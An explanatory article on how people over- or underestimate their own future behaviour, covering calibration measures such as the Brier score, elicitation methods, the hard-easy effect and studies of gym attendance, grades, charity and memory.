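# Overconfidence and underconfidence about one's own future behaviour: measurement, models and corrections

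## What does it mean to be wrong about your own future behaviour?

A self-prediction is a person's forecast of what they will do or whether they will succeed at something they attempt. Psychologists and economists have gathered such forecasts about exams, blood donation, home repairs and loan repayments, and compared them with what the same people then did. The forecasts are often too optimistic, but some are too pessimistic.

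People are overconfident about their own future behaviour when their believed success probability, q, is higher than their true success probability, p, and underconfident when it is lower. For example, someone might say there is a 90% chance they will exercise three times in the coming week. If the true chance is 60%, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. If they had said 40%, they would have been underconfident by 20 percentage points.

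Nobody can observe p for a single week, only whether the person exercised three times. One missed week hardly refutes the 90%, because a person whose chance really is 90% will still miss about one week in ten. But an observer can take all the weeks to which the person gave 90% and count how often they exercised three times. Predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the things given 70% happen. Where each person makes only one prediction, researchers pool across people. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store and asked how likely they were to finish their project within 30 days. Among those the researchers could reach again, the average answer was 92%, and 75% finished. Even of the 87 shoppers who had said 100%, only 74 finished.

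A person can be well calibrated and still know very little. Somebody who exercises in 60% of weeks and says "60%" every Sunday is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which weeks they will miss. They lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found this problem in *Crowds Believe in You*, a study of 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions. In these markets, people asked about their own futures, with questions such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?". The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. (Other users did much of the trading, so this is a crowd's error about a person more than the person's own.) Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities by a rule learned from past predictions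 and outcomes, improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices mainly failed to separate successes from failures, and adjusting them all by one rule cannot supply that information.

The direction of the error also depends on how the event is worded. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) surveyed pawnshop customers in Mexico City, who on average gave themselves a 92% chance of repaying and recovering their pawn, while 44% of the loans ended in default. They contrast these customers with American payday borrowers, whose predictions of their own future borrowing were 4 percentage points below the actual rate. Both groups were too optimistic, even though the payday borrowers' estimate was too low, because borrowing again is something they would like to avoid. To keep the sign of the error consistent, q and p have to refer to the outcome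 that counts as success.

Underconfidence also occurs in exercise. *How long can you hold on?*, a study of how accurately people estimate their physical performance, cites earlier work in which participants generally predicted fewer repetitions than they managed before their muscles gave out. Those predictions could be checked because the participants attempted the exercise. If someone gives themselves a 20% chance of finishing a beginners' running course and so never enrols, there is no outcome to compare with the 20%. Their p is the chance that they would have finished if they had enrolled, and it has to be estimated by other means.

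### "Will I do it?" and "If I do it, will it work?"

The everyday word "confidence" covers two beliefs. Matsumori, Iijima and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Behavior Change*, distinguish them with the example of a patient recovering from surgery who ought to exercise three times a week for three months. The first is the patient's belief about how likely they are to exercise if they intend to. Psychologists call this self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a given behaviour. The second is the patient's belief about how likely a fast recovery is if they do exercise.

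Either belief can be too high while the other is too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient holds these views, and ignore for simplicity the chance of a fast recovery without exercise:

| | Believed | True |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I will exercise three times a week | 90% | 50% |
| If I do, I will recover fast | 40% | 72% |
| I will exercise and recover fast | 36% | 36% |

The patient's overall forecast is exactly right, but both beliefs behind it are off by more than 30 points. Checking recoveries alone would not reveal these errors. Another patient might make the opposite errors, sure that exercise would cure them and wrongly sure that they could never keep it up. Telling that patient how well exercise works would increase their confidence in it, which is already too high.

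Matsumori and colleagues also distinguish perceived self-efficacy from actual self-efficacy, the objective chance that a person who intends to act will succeed in acting. These correspond to q and p for the step from intention to action. They note that actual self-efficacy is often hard to measure by questionnaire, and that researchers then use perceived self-efficacy instead. This substitution may do little harm when predicting who will exercise, but it cannot be used to study overconfidence because it assumes that q equals p.

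### Predictions, intentions, hopes and self-efficacy scores

Warshaw and Davis (1984) open *Disentangling Behavioral Intention (BI) and Behavioral Expectation (BE)* with a nervous baseball batter facing a star pitcher. He doesn't intend to strike out, but he thinks he probably will. These two answers are consistent, and only the second can be right or wrong as a forecast. A person who falls short of an intention may have lacked will or luck, but if they expected to fall short, they made no error of prediction.

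Questionnaires can blur the distinction between intentions and predictions. In *What Do Intention Scales Measure?*, Davis and Warshaw (1992) asked 203 American students what they had meant by their answers on standard seven-point intention scales for 16 behaviours. They concluded that the scales often measured what people expected to do. An old result about "intentions" may therefore be about predictions, and readers have to check the wording to know.

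A telephone survey by Poon and colleagues separated people's hopes, intentions and forecasts from what they later did. Interviewers asked people in Waterloo Region, Ontario, to name a project or activity they hoped to complete within three months and had not yet started. They asked how strongly people intended to do it, and the average among those who later reported back was about 8 out of 10. They asked separately for the probability of doing it, and the average was 67%. Three months later, 31% had done it. The strength of the intention correlated at 0.63 with the stated probability but at only 0.22 with what happened. People apparently based their forecasts on their intentions, which were a much weaker guide to the outcome than they assumed.

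Self-efficacy scores can be mistaken for predictions of behaviour. The standard item, as Matsumori and colleagues reproduce it, asks whether a person could exercise three times a week *if they wanted to*. Somebody can agree completely and still put the chance that they will exercise at 20%, because they know they will not want to. A high score followed by a missed week therefore does not prove overconfidence. The score may not even be a clean measure of perceived ability. Williams, in *A critique of the self-efficacy concept*, argues that when behaviour is under a person's own control, as most health behaviour is, answers about what they "can do" indicate motivation in a broad sense. Most people are physically able to go for a walk, so someone who says they can't may well mean that they don't want to enough.

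### Better than others, and too sure

Researchers have also used "overconfidence" for errors that have little to do with a q above p. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above other people. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

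The person with the 90% forecast is overestimating, but may or may not also think they exercise more than their colleagues. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, reports that runners who mistakenly expected to finish below average tended to be fairly accurate about their own race times but overrated the other runners. Raising these runners' estimates of their own speed would make their forecasts less accurate.

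Excessive certainty is harder to separate from overestimation. Moore and Healy point out that on a yes-or-no question, being too sure that one has the right answer is both errors at once. The same is true of giving a 90% chance to a week of exercise that deserves 60%. Separating the errors requires asking about a quantity, such as how many sessions the person will manage. Someone who answers "one, two at most, I'm certain" and then does four has underestimated themselves and been far too precise.

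Someone who predicts a low chance of success can be underconfident about their ability and still very sure of their forecast. For example, they might give themselves a 5% chance of keeping up with a class when the true chance is 40%.

### A decision model in plain words

Beliefs about oneself matter largely because people act on them, and a decision model describes how. It consists of the situations a person can be in (states), the things they can do in each (actions), the positive or negative rewards that follow, and the chances that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state (transition probabilities). For a patient with an injured ankle, the states might be "stiff", "improving" and "recovered", and the actions "do today's exercises" and "skip them". If exercising with a stiff ankle leads to "improving" seven times in ten, that transition probability is 0.7.

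The last part is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. With a weekly factor of 0.9, a recovery ten weeks away counts for about a third as much as one today, and with a factor of 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths as much.

In *Discovering User Types*, Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023) apply a model of this kind to health apps. The patient plans sensibly given how they perceive the world, but that perception can be wrong. Confidence is the chance the patient assigns to an action having its intended result, and short-sightedness is a low discount factor. Two patients may both skip their exercises, one because they doubt the ankle will ever improve and the other because an improvement months away matters little to them. Only the doubting patient may be making a mistake about probabilities. However, confidence in this model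 covers only whether an action will work, not whether the patient will do it. To represent both, one can follow Matsumori and colleagues and let the person choose an intention, with some chance that they never act on it.

A constant discount factor also cannot produce present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight over every later moment, so that plans change when the time comes. On Sunday, the effort of Wednesday's session and the fitness it brings both lie in the future, and the fitness looks worth the effort. On Wednesday evening, the effort is immediate and counts for more, so the person stays at home. With a constant factor, effort and benefit shrink at the same steady rate, so a session worth planning on Sunday is still worth doing on Wednesday. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model.

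Present bias concerns what people want and overconfidence concerns what they believe, so a person can be present-biased without being overconfident. For example, a present-biased person might carry out their plans for Wednesday evening only 40% of the time. If they know this about themselves, they may put the chance at 40% on Sunday and be exactly right. A naive person, who underestimates their own present bias, might behave the same way but forecast 90%.

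People can also trust their future selves too little. *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (University of Miami, 2026) describes research in which a "noisy self" model best fitted people's choices. Participants behaved as though their future selves might make mistakes, which almost never happened. They also undervalued future payoffs, which the researchers attributed to imagined outcomes fading rather than to a wish to have the money sooner. Together, the two tendencies explained the behaviour of roughly 90% of participants.

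### Why the sign might matter

Purely as forecasting errors, overconfidence and underconfidence differ only in sign. If the true probability is 60%, someone who says 90% should lower their forecast by 30 points and someone who says 30% should raise it by 30, and one recalibration rule could in principle handle both.

People who overrate their chance of finishing a course sign up and later have a result to learn from, while those who underrate it may stay away and learn nothing. Misjudging their own behaviour can also affect whether people accept help. When DiTraglia and colleagues required borrowers to repay in monthly instalments, with a small fee for lateness, defaults fell by 17.5%. When they made the instalments optional, only 11% of borrowers chose them. The optional plan resembles a commitment contract, a voluntary arrangement that penalises people or limits their options if they do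 not act as planned. The researchers suspect that overconfident borrowers turned it down because they saw no danger of defaulting, but they could not establish this, and their survey measure of overconfidence did not predict who accepted.

In *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck recount a thought experiment by the philosopher William James. He imagined being stranded in the Alps, able to escape only by leaping across a crevasse, and judged it best to believe he would make the leap because the belief would make success more likely. Krueger and Heck think James was wrong. If he was right even some of the time, raising the forecast q can raise the actual probability p, and the correct forecast then depends partly on which forecast the person makes. Although overconfidence and underconfidence are opposites by definition, this leaves open whether the same correction, reversed, works for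 both.

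## How are overconfidence and underconfidence about oneself measured?

Imagine that 100 people each state the probability that they will go for a run on Saturday, and that a researcher later checks who went. Sixty of them say 90% and the other forty say 30%. With these invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Forecast | People | Ran | Share who ran | Forecast minus share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
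| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | +30 points |
| 30% | 40 | 18 | 45% | −15 points |
| All (average 66%) | 100 | 54 | 54% | +12 points |

The simplest measure is mean bias, the average forecast minus the share of people who acted. In this example it is +12 points, so people were overconfident on average. But the forty people who said 30% were underconfident by 15 points, so lowering everybody's forecast by 12 points would make theirs worse. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. If twice as many people had said 30% as said 90%, and the same share of each group had run, the mean bias would have been zero even though both groups' forecasts were wrong.

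A calibration curve shows the two groups separately. It plots the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of people who acted on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration is a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal are overconfident and points above it are underconfident. In this example the curve rises from 45% on the left to 60% on the right, which is much flatter than the diagonal. The forecasts discriminate a little, since the people who said 90% ran more often, but a 60-point difference in forecasts corresponded to only a 15-point difference in the share who ran.

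The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each person, take the difference between the forecast (as a number from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if they ran, 0 if not), and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who said 90% and ran contributes 0.01, and someone who said 90% and stayed at home contributes 0.81. For all 100 people:

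(36 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.49 + 22 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.306

Saying 50% for everybody would have scored 0.25, so these forecasts were worse than having no opinion. The score splits into three parts, which show why:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

0.306 = 0.2484 + 0.063 − 0.0054

Uncertainty is 0.54 × 0.46, and depends only on how often people ran. It is also the score for giving everybody the correct average of 54%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the curve and the diagonal, 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.15². Squaring the gaps prevents the two groups' errors from cancelling. Resolution measures discrimination as the average squared distance between each group's actual rate and the overall rate, 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09². This is about 2% of the maximum, 0.2484, which would have required forecasts that perfectly separated the people who ran from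 those who didn't.

Replacing each forecast with its group's actual rate, 60% or 45%, would remove the calibration error and bring the score down to 0.243, barely better than forecasting 54% for everybody. Chen and colleagues found the same limit when they recalibrated Manifold's prices. The Brier score also has no sign, so finding the direction of the errors still requires the mean bias or the curve.

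### Getting people to reveal what they expect

All of these measures require a forecast, which researchers usually get by asking people for a probability. The answer can depend on whether people expect to actually do the task. Armor and Sackett, in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, asked some participants to predict their performance on tasks they expected to do, and others on tasks they did not expect to do. In three experiments, people who did not expect to do the task overestimated their performance, often by a lot, and their predictions did not correlate with how they did. The predictions of people who expected to do the task were very accurate. Researchers may therefore find more overconfidence if they ask people "how likely would you be to exercise if you joined a gym?" than if they ask new gym members about next week.

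Researchers can also ask for a count, such as how many of the next ten sessions a person will attend. They can then compare a single person's prediction with that person's record. If they ask how likely the person thinks each possible count is, they can also measure how sure the person is. Moore and Healy used this method with 82 students who took 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Before each quiz, the students moved 11 sliders to show how likely they thought each score from 0 to 10 was.

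Moore and Healy also paid students for accurate forecasts. A student earned 1 + 2s − w dollars, where s was the probability they had given to the score they then got, and w was the sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities. A student who put 100% on one score earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Under this kind of rule, people earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score has the same property. Someone who thinks their chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.33 if they say 90%.

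People who are paid for accurate predictions about themselves can change their behaviour to match. A student could have forecast a score of zero and then answered everything wrong on purpose. Moore and Healy calculated that this would earn $4, compared with the $25 that a good quiz result could bring, and they found little sign of it. On 492 easy quizzes there were 11 scores of 0 or 1, and only three of those followed a forecast below 2. The problem could be worse with exercise, because paying for accuracy gives someone who forecast 90% a new reason to go and someone who forecast 10% a reason to stay at home. To avoid this, the payment has to be small compared with what the behaviour is worth to the person.

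Researchers can also infer beliefs from choices instead of asking about them. Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, gave 60 people in Barcelona either a hard or an easy 20-question test and asked them to guess their scores. People overestimated their scores by 2.40 questions on the hard test and underestimated them by 1.85 on the easy test. They then chose six times between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and one where the chance depended on their rank in the group. Anyone who thought they had beaten most of the others should have preferred the second gamble. Those who took the hard test chose the second gamble an average of 3.16 times out of six, and those who took the easy test chose it 2.63 times. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split.

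The guesses were about people's own scores and the gambles were about their rank, so the difference between them doesn't show that people choose more sensibly than they talk. When Grieco and Hogarth asked about rank in words, 76% of participants said they were similar to the others, which fits their choices. Choices also depend on more than belief, since a person who dislikes unknown odds will take the 50% gamble even if they think they did well. And a gamble on whether someone will run on Saturday has the same flaw as a paid forecast, because it gives them a financial reason to run.

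People's choices can also show how certain they are. Someone who has to pay for every class they book and miss should book fewer than they expect to attend, and the less sure they are, the fewer they should book. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* applied this logic to estimates of uncertain quantities by penalizing errors in one direction more than errors in the other. People shifted their estimates to avoid the larger penalty, but by less than their knowledge warranted, which means they were too sure of their estimates.

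### Do people believe their own predictions?

Young children are the classic example of overestimation. In the meta-analysis *Children's overestimation of performance across age, task, and historical time* (2023), children's estimates of their performance were about 1.3 times their actual performance, and the excess shrank with age.

However, children may not expect the results they predict. In *Overoptimistic predictions and well-calibrated expectations*, 48 preschoolers played a game of chance and 64 played a memory game. As in earlier studies, they predicted unrealistically good results. But they were surprised when they achieved exactly those results, which suggests they had not thought them likely.

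A related experiment makes it less likely that the children were just delighted to win and only looked surprised. In *Did I really do that⁈* (Abutto and Gweon, 2025), 96 children aged four and five played a card game that depended on chance. Children who succeeded through their own unguided choices reported more surprise than children who had the same success with a reliable aid. Both groups won, so the pleasure of winning cannot explain the difference.

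*Young children’s overestimation of performance* describes a "wishful thinking" account, in which young children overestimate how well they will do because they often fail to separate what they want from what they expect. When asked about the future, they answer with their wishes. In some studies, even four-year-olds could usually remember their performance on a task and still predicted too much for the next one. This fits poorly with the rival explanation that children cannot keep track of how well they have done before.

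Adults' wishes also influence their forecasts. *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* found that college students' "desired grades predict their biased grade predictions". Wanting a good grade may make students believe they will get one, or it may only make them say so. The difference matters for any correction. If a person privately expects to miss half their sessions but says they will attend 90% because it sounds better, teaching them to say 50% will make their stated forecasts more accurate but won't change how they plan.

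A child's surprise at a result shows that the child did not regard it as nearly certain, but not whether the child gave it a 10% or a 40% chance. For most purposes, researchers therefore have to use the probability a person states and look for signs, such as choices or reactions, that the person means it.

### Can random error look like overconfidence?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence on confidence with general knowledge questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants. People choose an answer and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they get more right. This is the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy's quizzes show it too:

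| Quiz | Average score (out of 10) | Average estimate after the quiz | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Many researchers attributed the effect to how people think. Statisticians objected that random error in people's answers would produce much of it even if their beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

To see how, take 200 people who know their own chances exactly. Half have an 80% chance of success and half have 40%. When they answer the questionnaire, a quarter of each group slip and give the other number:

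| True chance | Said 80% | Said 40% | Average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 75 people | 25 people | 70% |
| 40% | 25 people | 75 people | 50% |
| Share who succeed | 70% | 50% | |

If we sort people by their forecasts, those who gave the high forecast look overconfident (80% against 70%) and those who gave the low one look underconfident. If we sort the same people by their true chances, those with good chances look underconfident and those with poor chances look overconfident, which is the hard-easy effect. Both patterns appear even though nobody in this example holds a wrong belief. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explains that one research tradition kept finding underconfidence and another overconfidence because they had sorted their data differently.

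The ends of the scale make this problem worse, because someone who believes 98% and answers carelessly can give a number that is far too low but at most two points too high. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) warn in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that on a scale from 0 to 100%, which most self-predictions use, such errors produce the same pattern as beliefs that really are too extreme.

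A third problem arises when the same result enters a calculation twice. If a group happens to get unlucky questions, its score falls, which makes the quiz look hard and also makes the group look overconfident, because overconfidence is measured as confidence minus score. *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) describes a recent example. A 2007 study had found that highly overconfident children did better over the course of a memory task than others. It defined overconfidence as predicted minus actual recall, so children with an unluckily low first score were more likely to count as overconfident, and low scores tend to rise the next time by chance alone (regression to the mean). Mengqi Hu and colleagues simulated 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on learning, and the 2007 analysis still found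 the advantage.

Moore and Healy explain the hard-easy effect as the result of sound reasoning from imperfect information. Someone who expects to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz may feel, after taking it, that they scored 9. Because they know such feelings are unreliable, they settle on an estimate in between, perhaps 8. On average, people therefore underestimate their scores on easy quizzes and overestimate them on hard ones.

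Critics also objected to the choice of questions, because people who write quizzes like surprising facts, on which sensible guesses fail. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had picked and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined field, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. People got 64% of the picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points with the picked questions and 1 point with the random ones.

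To test whether the random questions produced less overconfidence only because they were easier, Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of both kinds, with 65% correct answers in each. Overconfidence was 10 points for the picked questions and 5 for the random ones. They also examined the hard-easy effect in 17 of their own sets. Before any correction, each extra 10 points of correct answers went with 6.3 points less overconfidence. They then removed the estimated effect of careless answers, and measured difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other, so that the same lucky guesses could not affect both measures. The 6.3 points fell to 2.0, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. They caution that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined.

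Harvey (1997) had already answered this criticism, arguing that some overconfidence remains when researchers choose questions properly, and that people who explain overconfidence as regression use the word to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. The 5 points of overconfidence that remain on hard, randomly chosen questions give the first argument some support.

Juslin and colleagues suggest that questions about one's own abilities may work differently from general-knowledge questions. The selection problem, however, clearly carries over to predictions about oneself. Researchers ask about things people often fail to do, such as going to the gym or finishing home repairs, and hardly ever about turning up for work. A large mean bias for gym visits is therefore weak evidence about a person's forecasts in general.

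Random error cannot explain the biggest gaps. Careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, because someone who answers at random will average 50%. In Poon and colleagues' telephone survey, 31% of people completed their project and the average forecast was 67%. Noise could have raised a correct average of 31% only as far as 50%. The hardware store shoppers forecast 92% but finished in 75% of cases, when noise should have lowered their forecasts. Moore and Healy's account of a reasonable forecaster might still fit these results if people knew little about this particular project and relied on good experiences with other projects. The shoppers' reasoning would then be reasonable, but their forecasts would still be 17 points too high.

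The same check works for underconfidence. If people succeed 60% of the time but say 30%, their estimate is on the wrong side of 50%, which carelessness doesn't explain. The forty people in the first example, who said 30% and ran 45% of the time, are weaker evidence of underconfidence. Their gap could come from slips like those in the 200-person example. To rule that out, a researcher would need to ask them twice and see how much their answers changed.

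### Judging one person

For an individual, chance is a bigger obstacle than any of this. Suppose someone says they are 90% likely to do something in a given week, and then doesn't do it. A failure has a 10% chance if the forecast is right and a 40% chance if the true probability is 60%, so it is four times as likely in the second case. An observer who initially thought one in five such people were overconfident in this way should now put the chance that this person is at about one in two. One failure is therefore some evidence of overconfidence, but not proof. Any failure contradicts a forecast of exactly 100%, but many people who say 100% probably mean "almost certainly".

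Ten such weeks provide stronger evidence. A person whose chance of success each week really is 90% will succeed in six or fewer only about one time in 80. This assumes that the weeks are independent, but a single bout of flu can cause failures in three of them.

Underconfidence usually takes longer to establish than overconfidence. Say a person gives themselves a 30% chance on each of forty attempts and succeeds 18 times. If their chance really was 30% each time, they would do at least that well about one time in 30. That is reasonable evidence of underconfidence, but people who give themselves a 30% chance don't often try forty times.

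## When do people overestimate themselves, and when do they underestimate?

Most studies that compare self-predictions with later behaviour find that people overestimate themselves. They expect to give more, exercise more and finish sooner than they do. People underestimate themselves mainly when they forecast change, such as how much another hour of study will help. In one experiment, people greatly overestimated how often they would go to the gym, but did not foresee that being paid to go for a month would make them go more often afterwards.

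Some well-known evidence of overconfidence does little to show whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves. Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross (1990), in *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others*, had students predict events in their coming year at university, such as whether they would drop a course, and say how sure they were. In a companion project, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, had people predict how a particular peer would respond to various situations. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people in this research were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent across more than 10,000 judgments about themselves and others.

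In studies that compare people's confidence in their predictions with whether those predictions come true, a student who was 90% sure she would not vote, and then voted, counts as overconfident, even though she underestimated her chance of voting.

### Good deeds, and predictions about other people

The direction is clearer when researchers ask about behaviour that nearly everyone approves of. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and how many of their peers would. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports the results along with those of similar studies:

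| | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Help pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People overrated themselves in every row, by 23 to 67 points. They also overrated others, but by only 3 to 27 points.

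The puzzle-piece experiment suggests why people predict their own behaviour differently from other people's. A research assistant spilled a box of puzzle pieces in front of people who were either alone or in a group. People correctly predicted that others would help less in a group, but gave about the same prediction for themselves in both situations. Dunning's explanation is that people see others' behaviour as subject to circumstances, but their own as the product of their intentions. Another explanation, which the results in the table don't rule out, is that it's embarrassing to say you wouldn't help, but predicting that other people won't doesn't make you look bad.

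Other people's forecasts were more accurate on average than self-forecasts, but no better at identifying who would act. In one of the voting studies, predictions by strangers who knew five facts about a student's view of the election correlated at 0.48 with whether the student voted. The students' own predictions correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.51, even though the students knew far more about themselves.

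Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, found the same split for exams. Students' own predictions and those of their peers correlated equally well with the outcomes, but the peers were less overoptimistic. According to the forum post *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, the peer in one of their studies was anonymous and knew only the student's previous exam score. A commenter on the post objected that this forces the peer to rely on the track record, whereas somebody who knew the student might be taken in by their diligence or charm.

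Knowing a person well does not always make a forecast less accurate. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did. Dunning also cites a study of surgical residents in which ratings by supervisors and fellow residents predicted final exam results better than the residents' self-ratings.

People also predict their own completion times too optimistically, but not other people's, as Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. Students in one class had to email their instructor the name of a company they had chosen. They expected to do this 22 days before the deadline, and expected their classmates to do it 9 days before. On average, they did it 7 days before.

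### Going to the gym

If people only predict what sounds good, they should predict more carefully when money depends on the answer. Acland and Levy (2014) tested this in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not regularly go to a gym, and analysed data from 111 of them. They paid everyone's membership fee, counted visits from card swipes, and offered half the participants $100 for going twice a week for four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, everyone predicted their visits in five later weeks.

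At the first meeting, people predicted about 1.6 visits for a later week when they would not be paid. Across all conditions, their predictions were 2.5 to 5.5 times the actual number of visits. After the month, the predictions were still 2 to 4 times too high.

For four of the five weeks, people imagined holding a coupon that paid a fixed amount, between $1 and $7, for each day they went. They chose between the coupon and various sums of money, and the researchers honoured one randomly drawn choice for one person per session. Somebody who expects to go three times should value a $1 coupon at about $3, or somewhat less if going is a chore. On average, people valued it at about $3.40 and, when asked directly, predicted 3.3 visits with it. Their choices matched their predictions, so they probably believed what they predicted, although the small chance of being drawn made the financial incentive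 weak.

People also overestimated how much the coupons would increase their visits. Acland and Levy estimate that people expected a coupon paying $1 a visit to add 1.7 visits a week, but it added 0.6. They expected a $7 coupon to add 3.7, but it added 2.4. Few people held each kind of coupon, so the estimates of the actual effects are imprecise.

These participants may be worse than most at predicting gym visits, since 48% had not gone once in the previous 37 weeks and so had little recent experience to base a prediction on. But people who have gone can misremember how often. *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2023) reports another exercise experiment, in which people overestimated their past visits, and those who did so more also overestimated their future visits more.

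### Forgetting to do it

People can overestimate their memory as well as their self-control. In *Forgetting We Forget*, Ericson (2011) offered people a payment that they would receive only if they remembered to claim it months later. Their choices between this offer and smaller payments implied that they gave themselves a 76% chance of claiming it, but only 53% did.

Forgetting and procrastination can compound each other. Ericson's *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (2014) models the decisions of people who can both forget a task and put it off. In the model, present bias makes people delay, and the delay gives them more time to forget.

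People overestimate how often they will think back on their experiences. In *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017), how much people wanted to reminisce predicted their forecasts better than it predicted how much they reported reminiscing. Their wish to reminisce did not fade, but the experiences came to mind less often as time passed, and people had not allowed for that.

### Knowing how good you are and still expecting better

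People can overestimate how well they will do even when they know how good they are, so ignorance of their own ability explains only some overestimation. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, followed competitive bridge players at a local club for two months. The players predicted their result before each session and learned it afterwards. They knew how they compared with the other players and remembered their past performance without bias. They still predicted better results than they got, and the weaker players overestimated by more. They seem to have expected to beat their usual level in the next session.

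Students' grade predictions resemble those of the bridge players. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* cites earlier findings that the students with the worst exam results tend to overpredict, often by a few letter grades, while those with the best results tend to underpredict. Some of this pattern is due to chance, because bad luck on an exam both pushes a student towards the lowest-scoring group and makes their forecast look too high.

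*I Know I'll Get an A* avoids this problem by grouping psychology students by their grades from earlier semesters. Those with low averages still overestimated their final course grades the most, and those with high averages did not overestimate significantly. The grading scale may explain part of the difference, since a student who usually gets an A has hardly any room to predict a higher grade. So the evidence that weak students overestimate themselves is better than the evidence that strong students are underconfident.

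Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers across the United States to state a minimum goal for a real case and their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. A lawyer's success also depends on the judge and the other side, so these forecasts are partly about other people's behaviour.

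### Underestimating what will change

Acland and Levy's $100 offer also led people to underestimate themselves. In the two months after the offer ended, people who had received it went to the gym about 0.19 times a week more than the comparison group, which roughly doubled a very low average.

To test whether people had foreseen this lasting effect, Acland and Levy compared how the two groups revised their forecasts. Both groups lowered them over the month, but the group with the $100 offer lowered theirs by 0.42 visits a week less. If that group had foreseen the effect, they would have included it in their first forecast, and the two groups' revisions should have matched. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy estimated that the new habit was worth as much as a $2.60 payment per visit, and that people had foreseen only $0.16 of it.

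The evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. Acland and Levy classed only eight of the 54 people in the offer group as having formed a habit, the effect largely disappeared over the winter break, and it did not appear in weeks when people held a coupon. Habit is also only one interpretation. Some people may have found the gym less unpleasant than they expected, or made friends there. Others may have understood habits but not expected to go often enough to form one. That would be straightforward underconfidence, because 43 of the 54 completed all eight visits.

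The clearest underestimates come from research on learning. Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, told people that they would study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a test. In 12 experiments, people predicted little or no benefit from the extra rounds, although their scores rose a great deal. When asked directly, they agreed that studying helps, but they didn't use that belief in their forecasts.

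Learners also come to underestimate their recall as they practise. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002), in *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves*, had people study word pairs, predict what they would recall, take a test and repeat the process. People were slightly overconfident in the first round but markedly underconfident from the second round on, whether or not they were told which answers were right.

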